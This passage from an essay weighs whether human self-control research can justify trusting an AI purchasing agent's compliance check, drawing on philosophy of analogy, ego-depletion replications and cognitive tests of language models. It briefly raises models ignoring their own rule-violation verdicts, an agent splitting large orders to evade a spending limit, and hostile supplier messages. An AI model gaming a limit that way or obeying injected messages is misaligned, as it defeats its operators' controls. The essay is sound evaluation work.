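A company that runs all three tests will still have to trust its purchasing agent in situations it hasn't tested, and research on people seems most useful there. Bandara and colleagues pair an agent's compliance check with human inhibitory control. A simplified version of their argument would be that inhibitory control prevents rule-breaking in people, so a compliance check will prevent it in agents. Philosophers disagree about how arguments of this form work, but their accounts together make it fairly clear what this one is missing.

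### Hesse's table

The philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies as tables, with one column for the source and one for the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates her method with Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets might be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. Hesse called similarities and differences between the columns horizontal relations. Vertical relations connect the items within a column, and she thought they had to be causal. Reid had several horizontal relations but little idea whether there was a vertical relation between having a moon and supporting life.

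Known similarities make up the positive analogy, and known differences make up the negative analogy. If nobody knows whether a feature of the source has a counterpart in the target, it belongs to the neutral analogy, which the table below labels "unknown".

| In an employee | In the purchasing agent | Analogy |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the $10,000 limit | Its context window contains the limit | Positive |
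| She can tell that an order exceeds the limit | It can write that an order exceeds the limit | Positive |
| She remembers the limit from day to day | Software has to supply the limit each time | Negative |
| Habit or impulse sets a response in motion | Does anything similar happen? | Unknown |
| Inhibition holds the response back | Does the written verdict hold the action back? | Unknown |
| Inhibitory control makes her break fewer rules | Does the compliance check make it break fewer rules? | Unknown (the conclusion) |

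The known similarities between the employee and the agent all concern what they can know and judge. Inhibitory control is the way a judgement stops an action, and on this the agent's column contains only questions. These questions matter because the models that Chen and colleagues tested did not reliably follow their own verdicts. The table also relies on the assumption that inhibitory control makes people break fewer rules, which needs separate evidence.

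Counting the known rows is an unreliable way to settle the unknown ones. John Stuart Mill held that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the probability that they agree in any other is 0.9, but the count depends on how finely someone divides the properties. "Both stopped at the $45,000 order" could be one similarity or three (both noticed the amount, cited the limit and asked a manager). The person making the list also usually has a stake in the result, and will probably find more similarities if she is selling the agent than if she is auditing it.

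Some similarities are also irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules for swans as "is congruent with" does for line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to gather in groups.

Hesse therefore set three conditions. The source and target must share observable properties, the vertical relations in the source must be causal, and the target must not be known to lack a property essential to those relations. Physicists used to reason about heat as if it were a fluid, and this worked well until they discovered that heat is not conserved. Conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow, so by Hesse's standard the analogy was no longer acceptable. The compliance argument would fail in the same way if researchers showed that the agent's verdict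 does not influence what it does next.

Her conditions may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracts electricity, so he guessed that it would attract lightning as well. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal, but it was still a good guess, and he rightly concluded that it should be tested by experiment.

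### Bartha and Norton

Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, has developed a more flexible version of Hesse's approach. Anyone who argues by analogy must first state clearly how the relevant features of the source are connected to the feature she wants to carry over. The connection can be causal, but also statistical or mathematical. There must then be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target.

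*Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) gives an example from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. If the sides x and y add up to a constant c, the area is x(c − x), which is largest when x = c/2. Someone who knows this proof might guess that of all boxes whose edges have a given total length, the cube has the largest volume. The guess is a good one even before anybody proves it, because everything the proof relies on has a counterpart for boxes, including a formula for the volume and a method for maximising it.

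An advocate of the compliance argument would have to spell out the human half in the same way. She might say that when an employee detects a conflict between a rule and an action under way, detecting the conflict suppresses the action. Bartha calls the features on which such a connection depends its critical factors. An analogy passes his test if we know that the target has at least one of them and don't know that it lacks any. The purchasing agent has at least one, because it can detect conflicts with a rule. A critic could object that detection did not reliably suppress the action in the models Chen and colleagues tested, and the advocate could reply that the purchasing agent has different instructions and perhaps a different model. The argument probably passes until somebody checks whether detection suppresses the purchasing agent's actions.

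Passing this test shows little, because an unknown row can't count against an analogy. A company could therefore make its argument more likely to pass by not investigating. Bartha avoids this problem by claiming only that the conclusions of arguments that pass are "prima facie plausible", by which he means worth investigating. That is a reasonable verdict on the compliance argument, and it gives a company a reason to test the check but not to rely on it.

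In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton doubts that any general test can separate good analogies from bad ones. He argues that philosophers who write such tests keep adding conditions and still have to rely on intuition at the crucial moments. In his view, an analogical inference is good only if a fact about the particular case supports it. This fact, which he calls the "fact of analogy", has to cover both the source and the target.

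Norton's simplest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Galileo saw points of light through his telescope on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. They grew and then joined the bright part, much as sunlight on Earth reaches mountain peaks before it reaches the plains. The fact of analogy is that straight rays of sunlight produce the shadows in both places. From that fact, Galileo could use geometry to infer that there were mountains and calculate that the tallest was about four miles high. The comparison with Earth is dispensable, because he could equally have thought of someone turning her head towards a lantern, so that the tip of her nose lights up first.

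Engineers treat their own analogies as facts to measure. When hot gas flows through a tube, it loses momentum to the walls through friction, and it also loses heat to them. Osborne Reynolds proposed in the nineteenth century that the two processes work in the same way. In its modern form, his analogy is the equation

f/8 = St,

where f measures the friction and St the rate of heat transfer. Friction is much easier to measure, so the equation would be very useful if it held everywhere. Engineers found by experiment that it fails for smooth flow, and for liquids even in turbulent flow, and that it is a fairly poor approximation for gases in turbulent flow. They didn't get this answer by weighing up the similarities between heat and momentum.

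For the compliance argument, the fact of analogy would have to be something like "in both employees and this agent, judging that an action breaks a rule reliably stops the action". Researchers would have to study the agent to establish that this is true of it. Once they had, they could conclude that the check works without mentioning employees.

Bartha agrees with Norton that there is no universal formula for good analogies and that a successful one nearly always rests on some fact that unites its source and target. They disagree about whether researchers need to know that fact at the start. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought that the lines in the spectrum of a glowing gas might resemble the notes of a tuning fork, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks. Bartha thinks the idea was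 plausible enough to test, although it turned out to be wrong, and he objects that under Norton's theory the physicists would have had no warrant for it.

Bartha seems right about this, since a theory that counts only well-supported analogies is little help to someone deciding what to study next. But the disagreement is about when an analogy justifies an investigation, and neither philosopher gives a company grounds to skip the investigation and trust the check.

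### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists face a similar problem when they use animals to learn about people. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls it the extrapolator's circle. A toxicologist who uses rats to learn whether a chemical causes cancer in people has to know that rats are a good guide. To know that, she seems to need to know how the chemical affects people, and then she wouldn't need the rats. Likewise, employees are a good guide to the AI purchasing agent only if its compliance check works the way their inhibitory control does. Anyone who knew enough about the check to be sure of that would already know whether it is effective.

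A researcher could assume that findings carry over unless there is reason to think otherwise. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott objects to this in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, because the assumption makes it easiest to justify conclusions about the systems we know least about.

Steel's solution is to compare only part of the mechanism, a method he calls comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out, step by step, how a cause produces its effect in the source. They then compare the source and target at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. They can often concentrate on late stages, because a difference at an early stage matters only if it affects a later one.

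Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds. It causes cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and researchers can't ethically feed it to people to see which animal people resemble, but they could compare how the three species metabolize it. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and people did not. In rats, a product of aflatoxin bound to DNA in liver cells and caused a particular kind of mutation, and human cells in the laboratory showed the same kind. Steel concludes that rats are a better guide than mice to aflatoxin's effect on people.

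The corresponding stages in the purchasing agent would be receiving the rule, judging that the order breaks it, and not placing the order because of that judgement. The agent and the employee seem most likely to differ at the last stage, where a person would use inhibition. A researcher could take small orders that the agent would normally place, insert a judgement into its reasoning trace that the order is not allowed, and count how often the agent then doesn't place it. If the inserted judgement made little difference, the human research would be a poor guide to the check.

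Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, doubt that Steel has escaped the circle. The comparison of metabolism drew on studies of people or human samples, and they argue that once such studies exist, the rat studies are redundant. This seems too strong. The human cells showed only mutations, while the rat experiments linked the poison to cancer. Partial knowledge of people combined with fuller knowledge of rats can support a conclusion that neither supports alone.

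The objection is more damaging for the purchasing agent, because researchers aren't limited to partial knowledge of it. They can ask it to place thousands of forbidden orders with an imaginary supplier and count how many it places. Every order has to go through a tool call, so the tool call is the obvious late stage to compare. But counting forbidden tool calls already measures how often the agent breaks the rule, so data about employees would add nothing.

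Howick and colleagues also warn that researchers often misunderstand mechanisms they think they know. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs to reduce extra heartbeats because this seemed likely to prevent sudden death. In a trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those taking either of two such drugs died of irregular heartbeats or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those taking a placebo. The drugs had also activated some mechanism that nobody suspected. A compliance check could go wrong similarly if it reduced the number of orders above $10,000 by prompting the agent to split them.

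A mechanism found in the laboratory may not have the same effect outside it. St John's wort, a herbal remedy, increases the activity of enzymes that break down many drugs and steroids. Yet in a clinical study it did not reduce the steroid levels that researchers measured, presumably because the body compensated. Some drugs even cause the condition they are meant to treat, as when epilepsy medicines bring on seizures. A check that works on short, tidy test orders might therefore help less, or even do harm, in a long job full of suppliers' emails.

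Steel also claims to prove only a limited result. Russo (2009), in a largely favourable review titled *Comparative process tracing*, explains that the result applies when, in the source, the cause doesn't promote the outcome by one route and prevent it by another. The cause then promotes the outcome in the target too, provided that the mechanism works undisturbed in at least some cases there. Reasoning about a rule might fail the first condition even in people, since it can help an employee notice a violation and also help her think of an excuse. If the condition did hold, the result would give only the direction of the effect and not its size, so a check that stopped one forbidden order in a thousand would satisfy it.

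Russo adds that researchers can know that a cause works in the target without knowing the mechanism, much as Guest and Martin argue that a network's behaviour doesn't show how it works. Russo also describes a rival view, held by the philosopher Francesco Guala, that whether a finding carries over is always a hypothesis for researchers to test. Steel thinks this view doesn't resolve the circle, but it is probably good enough for an agent that a company can test quickly.

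Knowledge of mechanisms can still be useful when it shows that two cases differ. Benoxaprofen, an anti-inflammatory drug, worked well in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients. Howick and colleagues think doctors should have suspected the danger, because the liver breaks the drug down and frail old people have reduced liver function. Similarly, a company that knows the agent reads its rules and suppliers' messages in one context window has a reason to test the agent with hostile messages, even if employees rarely fall for them.

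Some philosophers think an analogy can provide evidence about something researchers can't experiment on. Physicists can't experiment on black holes, but they have built laboratory systems that obey equations of the same form as those used to model black holes. Radin Dardashti and colleagues argue that observing these systems can help confirm predictions about black holes. Critics reply that nobody knows whether the equations actually describe black holes. Someone using research on employees to predict how a future AI system will behave is in an even weaker position, because she has no agreed equations for either.

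### From one language model to another

For an AI system that nobody can test yet, existing language models may be a better source than people. Even so, a finding about one model may not hold for the next. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, considers what it would mean for two models to share a mechanism, and distinguishes five ways in which their parts might correspond:

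- They do the same job.
- They sit in a similar place in the network.
- They appear at a similar point in training.
- They interact with other parts in the same way.
- They correspond to similar geometric patterns in the network's weights or activity.

Trott applied two of these, place and timing, to attention heads, small components that determine how much a model draws on each earlier piece of text when processing the current one. Trott looked for heads that attend mainly to the immediately preceding piece in four sizes of Pythia model, with nine versions of each size trained from different random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices made in training. The heads developed at very similar times in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps, and a single curve accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly they attended to the previous piece. Their location was much less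 consistent. In the smallest models, for example, they tended to form in either the third or the fourth layer.

Trott chose a simple component and closely related models because a mechanism that didn't carry over between such models would be unlikely to carry over anywhere. He measured only what the heads attended to, so the experiment doesn't show that they do the same job in every model. If researchers have to be this careful about models that learned from the same text, the claim that "the agent has inhibitory control too" is far too vague. Bandara and colleagues claim only that the check does the same job as human inhibition, and Trott regards a shared job as the minimum for calling two components the same. But two systems can do the same job through different mechanisms, as Guest and Martin's two clocks do, so the check could still fail on unusual orders that an employee would handle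 well.

### What the analogy is worth in numbers

A calculation shows how much depends on the chance that the mechanism is shared. All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose that the purchasing agent meets a forbidden order of a kind nobody has tested, and that the safe outcome is for it to hold back. If the check works in the same way as a person's inhibitory control, the probability of the safe outcome is 0.9. If it works in some other way, the probability is 0.5. Let p be the chance that the mechanism is shared. Then

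P(safe) = 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.4p.

If p is 0.2, the total is 0.18 + 0.40 = 0.58. Someone who ignored the human research would say 0.50, so the analogy raises the estimate by only 0.08. The total changes with p as follows.

| Chance of a shared mechanism | Probability of the safe outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.90 |

To reach even 0.80, she would need to be 75% sure that the mechanism is shared. More research on employees could make her more confident in the 0.9, but it wouldn't make her that sure the mechanism is shared, because p depends partly on the agent, so she has to study the agent to estimate it.

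The analogy adds even less if the agent would probably behave well anyway. Suppose that a capable model with the rule in its prompt would hold back with probability 0.85 without a human-like mechanism. With p still at 0.2, the total is 0.18 + 0.68 = 0.86, so the analogy adds only 0.01. In general, it adds p multiplied by the difference between the probabilities of holding back with and without the mechanism. It therefore matters most when the mechanism is probably shared and the agent would be unreliable without it.

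A small amount of direct testing can outweigh this. Suppose she has no idea how often the agent holds back and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so her estimate for the next order is 0.50. The rule of succession puts the estimate after s successes in n trials at (s + 1)/(n + 2), so one test in which the agent holds back raises it to about 0.67. That is about twice as far as the analogy moved her. The comparison holds only if the test order is like the ones the agent will meet later, and a company can't test every kind of order. But unfamiliar orders are also where the company has least reason to assume that the agent and an employee work alike.

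She also has to avoid counting the human research twice. Probability theory lets people revise their beliefs when they learn something new, but psychologists knew about inhibitory control long before anyone built this agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how analogies can still be used to set an investigation's starting probability. If she has already used the research on employees to set hers at 0.58, she can't cite it again as independent support after testing the agent.

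Tests of the agent can change p, the probability that the mechanism is shared. Suppose she inserts the "not allowed" verdicts into the agent's reasoning traces and it nearly always holds back. If that result has a probability of 0.9 when the mechanism is shared and 0.3 when it isn't, Bayes' rule raises p from 0.2 to about 0.43, and the probability of the safe outcome rises to about 0.67. That figure is still too low, because she should also raise the 0.5 probability of a safe outcome without a shared mechanism. A verdict that reliably holds back the agent's actions makes it safer whether or not anything similar happens in a person.

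## Is the human science of self-control settled enough to borrow?

The compliance argument starts from the claim that inhibitory control makes an employee break fewer rules. The calculation above generously assumed that an agent whose check worked like a person's would hold back nine times in ten. If psychologists are wrong about people, the argument would be wrong about the agent too, even if the agent matched an employee perfectly. That risk varies a lot between findings. Some results about self-control have held up for decades, while one of the most famous collapsed and then partly recovered within thirty years.

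### Ego depletion

The psychologist Roy Baumeister noticed that people's self-control seemed to wear out with use. Navy personnel couldn't watch their sonar screens indefinitely, even when a missed submarine might kill them, and people who tried to diet and stop smoking at the same time did badly at both. He recalls in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* that this suggested to him that self-control runs on a limited supply of energy.

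He and his colleagues described their first tests in *Ego depletion* (1998). People who made themselves eat radishes instead of tempting chocolates later gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles. People who had suppressed their emotions did worse at anagrams. Hundreds of later experiments followed the same plan, in which one group does a task that takes self-control, another does an easier version, and then both do an unrelated task.

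In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 of these tests in *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control*. The average effect was d = 0.62, meaning that the two groups' average scores differed by 0.62 standard deviations of individual scores. If scores follow a normal distribution, a random person from the depleted group would do worse than a random person from the other group about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if depletion did nothing. Hagger and colleagues also calculated that cancelling the effect would take 50,445 unpublished experiments with an average result of zero.

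Carter and McCullough (2014), in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, were less impressed. They had failed to produce the effect themselves and had turned to the 2010 analysis for advice on designing a better experiment. They noticed that it hadn't dealt properly with publication bias. A small study gives an imprecise estimate, so it reaches statistical significance only if the estimate happens to be large. If journals mostly print significant results, the small studies in print will show bigger effects than the large ones. Carter and McCullough fitted a line to the published results,

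effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error,

and read off b₀, the effect that a perfectly precise study should find. It was no different from zero. They acknowledged that this method can correct too much when an effect is real.

Baumeister argues that luck can't explain hundreds of positive findings, because it would have produced just as many in the opposite direction. But if researchers and editors expect people to do worse when depleted, studies that find the opposite may never be published. *A series of meta-analytic tests of the depletion effect* (Carter, Kofler and colleagues, 2015) found very little evidence that the effect was real, "at least when assessed with the methods most frequently used in the laboratory".

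### Three attempts to replicate it

Hagger also led the next step, a large experiment with a plan fixed in advance so that nobody could leave out disappointing results. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) reported results from 23 laboratories and 2,141 people. According to Discover's *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?*, 22 of the laboratories had predicted at least a small effect. The measured effect was d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

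Baumeister objects that the organisers rejected the procedures he suggested and used a short computer task that hardly tired anyone. The organisers said they chose the task on his recommendation, but he says he knew nothing about it and had only passed it along.

Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tried to avoid such a dispute by asking experts on depletion to propose the tasks. Thirty-six laboratories tested 3,531 people, and each laboratory used one of two procedures. In one, people crossed out every letter "e" on a page. On a second page, half of them had to follow a harder rule that depended on the neighbouring vowels. Everyone then tried to trace figures without lifting the pen, which was impossible for most of the figures. In the other procedure, people wrote about a recent trip for five minutes, half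 of them without using the letters A or N. They then answered questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

The overall effect was d = 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The data were about 4.4 times as likely under no effect as under an effect of around 0.30. Estimates from single laboratories ranged from −0.29 to 0.83, so one laboratory's result alone could have suggested a large effect, no effect or a reversed one. People given the harder crossing-out rule stopped tracing about 27 seconds sooner, out of roughly 17 minutes.

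These results only partly support Baumeister's claim that most failed replications never put people into a depleted state. The people who had to avoid the letters A and N found their task much harder than the others did (d = 3.09), yet their answers afterwards were no worse (d = 0.01). Across both procedures, the harder tasks made people feel only slightly more tired (d = 0.24), so a task can evidently be hard without being tiring. The depletion effect was larger among people who did feel tired, but Vohs and colleagues treat that pattern as exploratory.

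The researchers had also excluded 30% of their participants under rules set in advance. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. Baumeister complains, apparently about this project, that an editor made the researchers bury the successful analysis in an online supplement. The details are in the supplement, but the abstract reports the 0.08 effect.

*Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used a much longer first task. People spent 30 to 40 minutes on an antisaccade task, which requires looking away from something that suddenly appears and would normally draw the eyes, and then did a go/no-go task. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect was between 0.31 and 0.35, with almost no variation between samples.

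Suppose a company had wanted to model a purchasing agent on the best research available in each of these years.

| Year | Evidence | d | Chance that a depleted person does worse | What the company might have copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 198 published tests | 0.62 | 67% | Skip checks on small orders to save willpower for large ones |
| 2016 | 23 laboratories | 0.04 | 51% | Nothing, so restore the checks |
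| 2021 | 36 laboratories | 0.06 | 52% | Nothing |
| 2025 | 14 samples, longer task | 0.31–0.35 | 59–60% | Give the agent a break every half hour |

The 2010 design would have had by far the most published support, but it would have made the agent less safe for no benefit. The 2025 design is based on better evidence about people but is no better suited to an agent, which has no energy to save. An agent may well get worse during a long job, but a more likely cause is the text accumulating in its context window. A rest would not help with that, though clearing some of the text might.

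### Vindication or ordinary fatigue

Baumeister thinks that after the 2025 result "the case should be settled". He counts two complete successes and two partial ones among the multi-laboratory projects, and suggests that ego depletion may be the best-replicated finding in social psychology. But his theory has changed since 1998. Depleted people can perform well with a good enough incentive, so he now thinks they are conserving energy rather than running out of it. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review that defends the theory, also emphasises conservation over exhaustion.

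Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist whose own laboratory had failed to find the effect, also finds the new result convincing. But in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he argues that it shows fatigue, which people have known about for over a century. Some of the theory's originators had insisted that depletion was different from fatigue and could result from a few minutes of resisting a biscuit. Fatigue usually takes hours of effort, and according to the leading theories it makes people less willing to try, not less able. Inzlicht discloses that he once wrote a methods paper with Dang.

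He also points out that a result from a 40-minute task does nothing for the many earlier studies that used short ones. Researchers would have to repeat those studies with longer tasks and about 320 people each. The usual rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting an effect is

people per group ≈ 15.7/d²,

which gives about 330 people in total for d = 0.31. For d = 0.62 it gives only 82, so researchers who trusted the 2010 figure would have run studies far too small to detect the effect that Dang and colleagues found.

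Baumeister seems right that hard mental work can impair later self-control, and Inzlicht seems right that the theory became famous for a different claim. It is still unclear whether self-control has a supply of its own, and the 2025 experiment can't settle this. Baumeister now calls depletion "a kind of fatigue", and both accounts predict that paying tired people will restore their performance. Researchers could compare 40 minutes of the antisaccade task with 40 minutes of equally tiring work that needs little self-control. If only the antisaccade task impaired later performance, that would support a separate supply.

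Even the role of time isn't settled. *Ego Does Not Deplete over Time* reports an online experiment that tested whether the effect grows as people spend longer on a demanding task, and found that it does not.

### Tasks, questionnaires and the reliability paradox

The compliance argument requires that people differ in inhibitory control and that having more of it makes them better at following rules. It doesn't depend on ego depletion. Psychologists measure inhibitory control in two ways that should agree. Laboratory tasks record how well someone overrides a response, and questionnaires ask whether people agree with statements such as "I am good at resisting temptation".

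Steimke, Stelzel and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposing Self-Control*, cite a meta-analysis in which self-reports and behavioural tasks agreed weakly or not at all. Results for individual tasks are mixed. In a stop-signal task, people press a key to show which way an arrow points, but must hold back if the arrow turns red. An early study of 136 students found that more impulsive students took longer to stop, with a correlation of about 0.3. Michel, Garnier-Allain and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control*, tested 144 students and found moderate evidence that stopping time is unrelated to the tendency to act rashly when emotional. Steimke and colleagues, however, found that scores on their own attention task correlated with people's reports of their self-control.

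People's scores on different self-control tasks also correlate weakly. In a flanker task, people respond to a symbol in the middle of a row and ignore the symbols on either side, which seems to need much the same ability as ignoring the word in a Stroop task. Yet Snijder, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks*, report that the correlation between the two was below 0.20 across several studies. They quote one group of researchers who concluded that "we should perhaps stop thinking about inhibition as a general cognitive construct".

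One problem is that the scores are unreliable, so the same people rank in a different order when they retake the test. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, retested people on seven classic tasks, including the Stroop, flanker, stop-signal and go/no-go tasks. The retest reliabilities ranged from 0 to 0.82, with a median of about 0.40. This is surprising because almost any laboratory can reproduce the effects that some of these tasks produce.

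An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that mismatched colour words slow people down by 80 milliseconds on average, and that people differ very little, so that the standard deviation of their true slowing is 15 milliseconds. Random error in measuring each person has a standard deviation of 20. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people:

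15² / (15² + 20²) = 225/625 = 0.36.

With 50 participants, the standard error of the average is 25/√50, or about 3.5 milliseconds. The average slowing is more than 20 times that, so it is easy to detect. If people differed more, with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, reliability would rise to 0.80, but the standard error would rise to about 6.3 milliseconds, making the estimate of the average less precise. Hedge and colleagues call this a paradox because similarity between people makes an effect easy to reproduce but makes the task poor at telling them apart.

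As with the animal tests, unreliable scores hide real relationships. The correlation that researchers observe is roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

A weak correlation between a self-control task and a questionnaire does not prove that they measure different things, because unreliable measurement lowers the observed correlation. If self-control on the task and in daily life truly correlated at 0.5, and the task had a reliability of 0.5 and the questionnaire 0.8, researchers would expect to observe a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.32.

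The formula can also estimate the true correlation from the observed one. If the Stroop and flanker tasks each have a reliability of 0.40, an observed correlation of 0.20 would imply a true correlation of 0.5, which is respectable but too low for the two tasks to measure a single ability. Snijder and colleagues re-estimated people's scores on a set of control tasks with a statistical model that separates random variation from stable differences. Reliability became good or excellent for almost all of the tasks, but the correlations between different tasks stayed low. Noise therefore can't fully explain the low correlations, and the tasks probably measure largely separate abilities.

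This makes the human half of the compliance argument much less secure than it sounds. Anyone who says that inhibitory control prevents rule-breaking has to specify which kind, since a person who is good at ignoring distracting words may be only average at ignoring distracting arrows. Self-control questionnaire scores do predict success in life, but they don't identify a mechanism for an engineer to copy. High scorers are people who say they resist temptation, so it's unsurprising that they behave better. Researchers also dispute whether exerting control makes people more honest.

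### Are there two systems?

The reasoning loop also borrows from dual-process theory. Psychologists disagree even about that theory's basic premise, that thinking divides into two kinds. In 2013, Evans and Stanovich addressed the main criticisms, which are that the theory's definitions are vague and vary between writers, that the features of each kind of thinking often don't occur together, and that fast and slow thinking may differ only in degree.

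The features attributed to each system do not always occur together. An experienced buyer can see at a glance that a supplier's quote is too high. Her judgement is fast and effortless, which sounds like System 1, but she is applying a rule she once learned deliberately, and she is usually right. Evans and Stanovich can answer that slowness and rule-following are not part of their definition of System 2 thinking. This makes the theory easier to defend but leaves much less in it for AI safety to borrow.

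Each "system" is also a family of processes. Fast thinking includes emotional reactions, innate responses and skills practised until they become automatic, which have little in common except that they can run without working memory. A box marked "System 1" in a diagram of an agent therefore doesn't correspond to any single process in a person. Stanovich divides slow thinking as well, separating the ability to override a first response from the disposition to notice that it needs overriding.

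A related theory of self-control contrasts a "hot" impulsive system with a "cool" reflective one. If one cool system restrained every impulse, people who were good at resisting one kind of distraction should tend to be good at resisting others. Steimke and colleagues tested this by asking 116 people to identify a briefly displayed letter while disgusting, erotic or neutral pictures appeared as distractions. All three kinds of picture made people slower and less accurate, but those most affected by one kind were not especially affected by the others. The scores were only moderately reliable, so the study could have missed a weak connection, though probably not a strong one.

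The tasks that Snijder and colleagues studied come from a theory that distinguishes two kinds of control: proactive control, in which people prepare before a difficulty arises, and reactive control, in which they respond once it has. This division differs from the one between fast and slow thinking, since both halves are kinds of control. A purchasing agent could have something loosely like each, with a rule that stays in its prompt throughout a job and a check that runs only when an order is large. Dual-process theory would not have led to that comparison, and a company could easily test which arrangement works better.

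### Findings that are safer to borrow

The Stroop effect has none of ego depletion's problems. Across many laboratories, mismatched words slow down almost any group of readers. The poor reliability of individual scores doesn't threaten this result, because it concerns the group average rather than how people rank against one another. Group results for the two kinds of control also look fairly good. An earlier study of the same set of tasks confirmed 20 of 26 predictions.

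Being a group result isn't enough, though. Ego depletion was also a group result, and hundreds of published studies had supported it by 2010, but it had not been tested in a large experiment whose researchers had committed in advance to publishing whatever they found. An engineer who wants to borrow from psychology should look for such an experiment first and give little weight to the number of published studies.

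The involvement of the prefrontal cortex in control is also well supported. People with prefrontal damage make errors on card-sorting tests, and brain scans show prefrontal activity when people resist temptation or calm themselves down. Claims about what each region does are less certain, as the conflicting evidence on the anterior cingulate showed. Naming a software module after that region relies on one of these claims.

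The best-established findings are often the least useful to an engineer. Knowing that control depends on the prefrontal cortex tells us where it happens in a person, but that doesn't help someone write software. The Stroop effect is more helpful because it concerns behaviour. A heavily practised response can interfere with an instruction to do something else, even when the person understands the instruction. This suggests testing an AI purchasing agent with an unusual rule, such as rejecting every order that is complete and correctly filled in, and counting how often it approves one anyway.

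## Do language models have the control processes the names suggest?

Researchers have given language models versions of the Stroop task and many of the other tests that psychologists use to study self-control. Some have also looked inside the models to find what produces the scores. Their results show how closely the pairs in Bandara and colleagues' mapping match. A model matches people in behaviour if it gets similar results on the same test, and in function if some part of it does the same job as the human process. It matches them in mechanism only if that part also works through similar steps.

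### Inhibition

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tests to 54 open-weight models, ranging from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. In the Stroop test, a written label replaced the coloured ink, and the model had to report the label and ignore the word. The models got 92.6% right when the word and label agreed, but only 55.5% when they conflicted. People's accuracy on the original task fell much less, from 97.6% to 92.5%.

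These averages include many small models. The table gives error rates as percentages, with a separate column for the nine models with at least 27 billion weights.

| Test | People | All 54 models | Nine large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop: extra errors when word and colour conflict | 5.1 | 37.1 | 9.4 |
| Flanker: extra errors when the neighbouring symbols conflict | 5.9 | 12.5 | 15.9 |
| Go/no-go: responses that should have been withheld | 21.4 | 25.4 | 0 |

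On the Stroop test, the large models made 4.3 percentage points more extra errors than people, with an interval from −3.1 to 14.2, so they may be no worse than people. They made no errors on the go/no-go test, but they may have had nothing to inhibit. People make errors on this test because they are responding quickly and are used to pressing the button, whereas the models had no time limit and no button.

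The Stroop comparison has a similar weakness. People show the effect mainly by slowing down, which the text version can't measure. Nobody gave the text version to people, and they might make hardly any mistakes if they could read the labels without time pressure. The large models therefore match people only in behaviour, and only on some tests. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, so their figures don't cover the strongest systems.

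A correct answer also doesn't show that the habitual one had no influence. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured that influence in 11 open-weight models with between 1 and 9 billion weights. A typical prompt said that "doctor" means "forest" and then asked for a word related to "doctor". The right answer was "forest" and the familiar one was "hospital". A control prompt gave the same new meaning to a bland word such as "class". For each prompt, Wang calculated

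S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital),

and defined interference as S for the control minus S for the conflict. In one Gemma model with 2 billion weights, S was 16.8 with "class" and 8.0 with "doctor". "Forest" was therefore about 19 million times as likely as "hospital" in the control prompt, and only about 3,000 times as likely in the other. The model would still nearly always prefer the right answer, so an accuracy score would miss the interference.

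Average interference was positive in all 11 models. For three of the four kinds of redefinition (all except words redefined as their opposites), interference was greater when the model initially preferred the familiar answer more strongly, much as a stronger habit is harder for a person to override.

Wang used those opposites to study the mechanism in five models with 1 to 2 billion weights. A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes text. Wang copied activations from the control prompt into the conflict prompt at three words (the redefined word, its new meaning and the later question word). This restored almost all of the lost preference for the right answer. Wang then took the activations for the new meaning from an unrelated item. The familiar answer still became less likely, but the right answer lost even more support, and recovery fell in all 142 cases.

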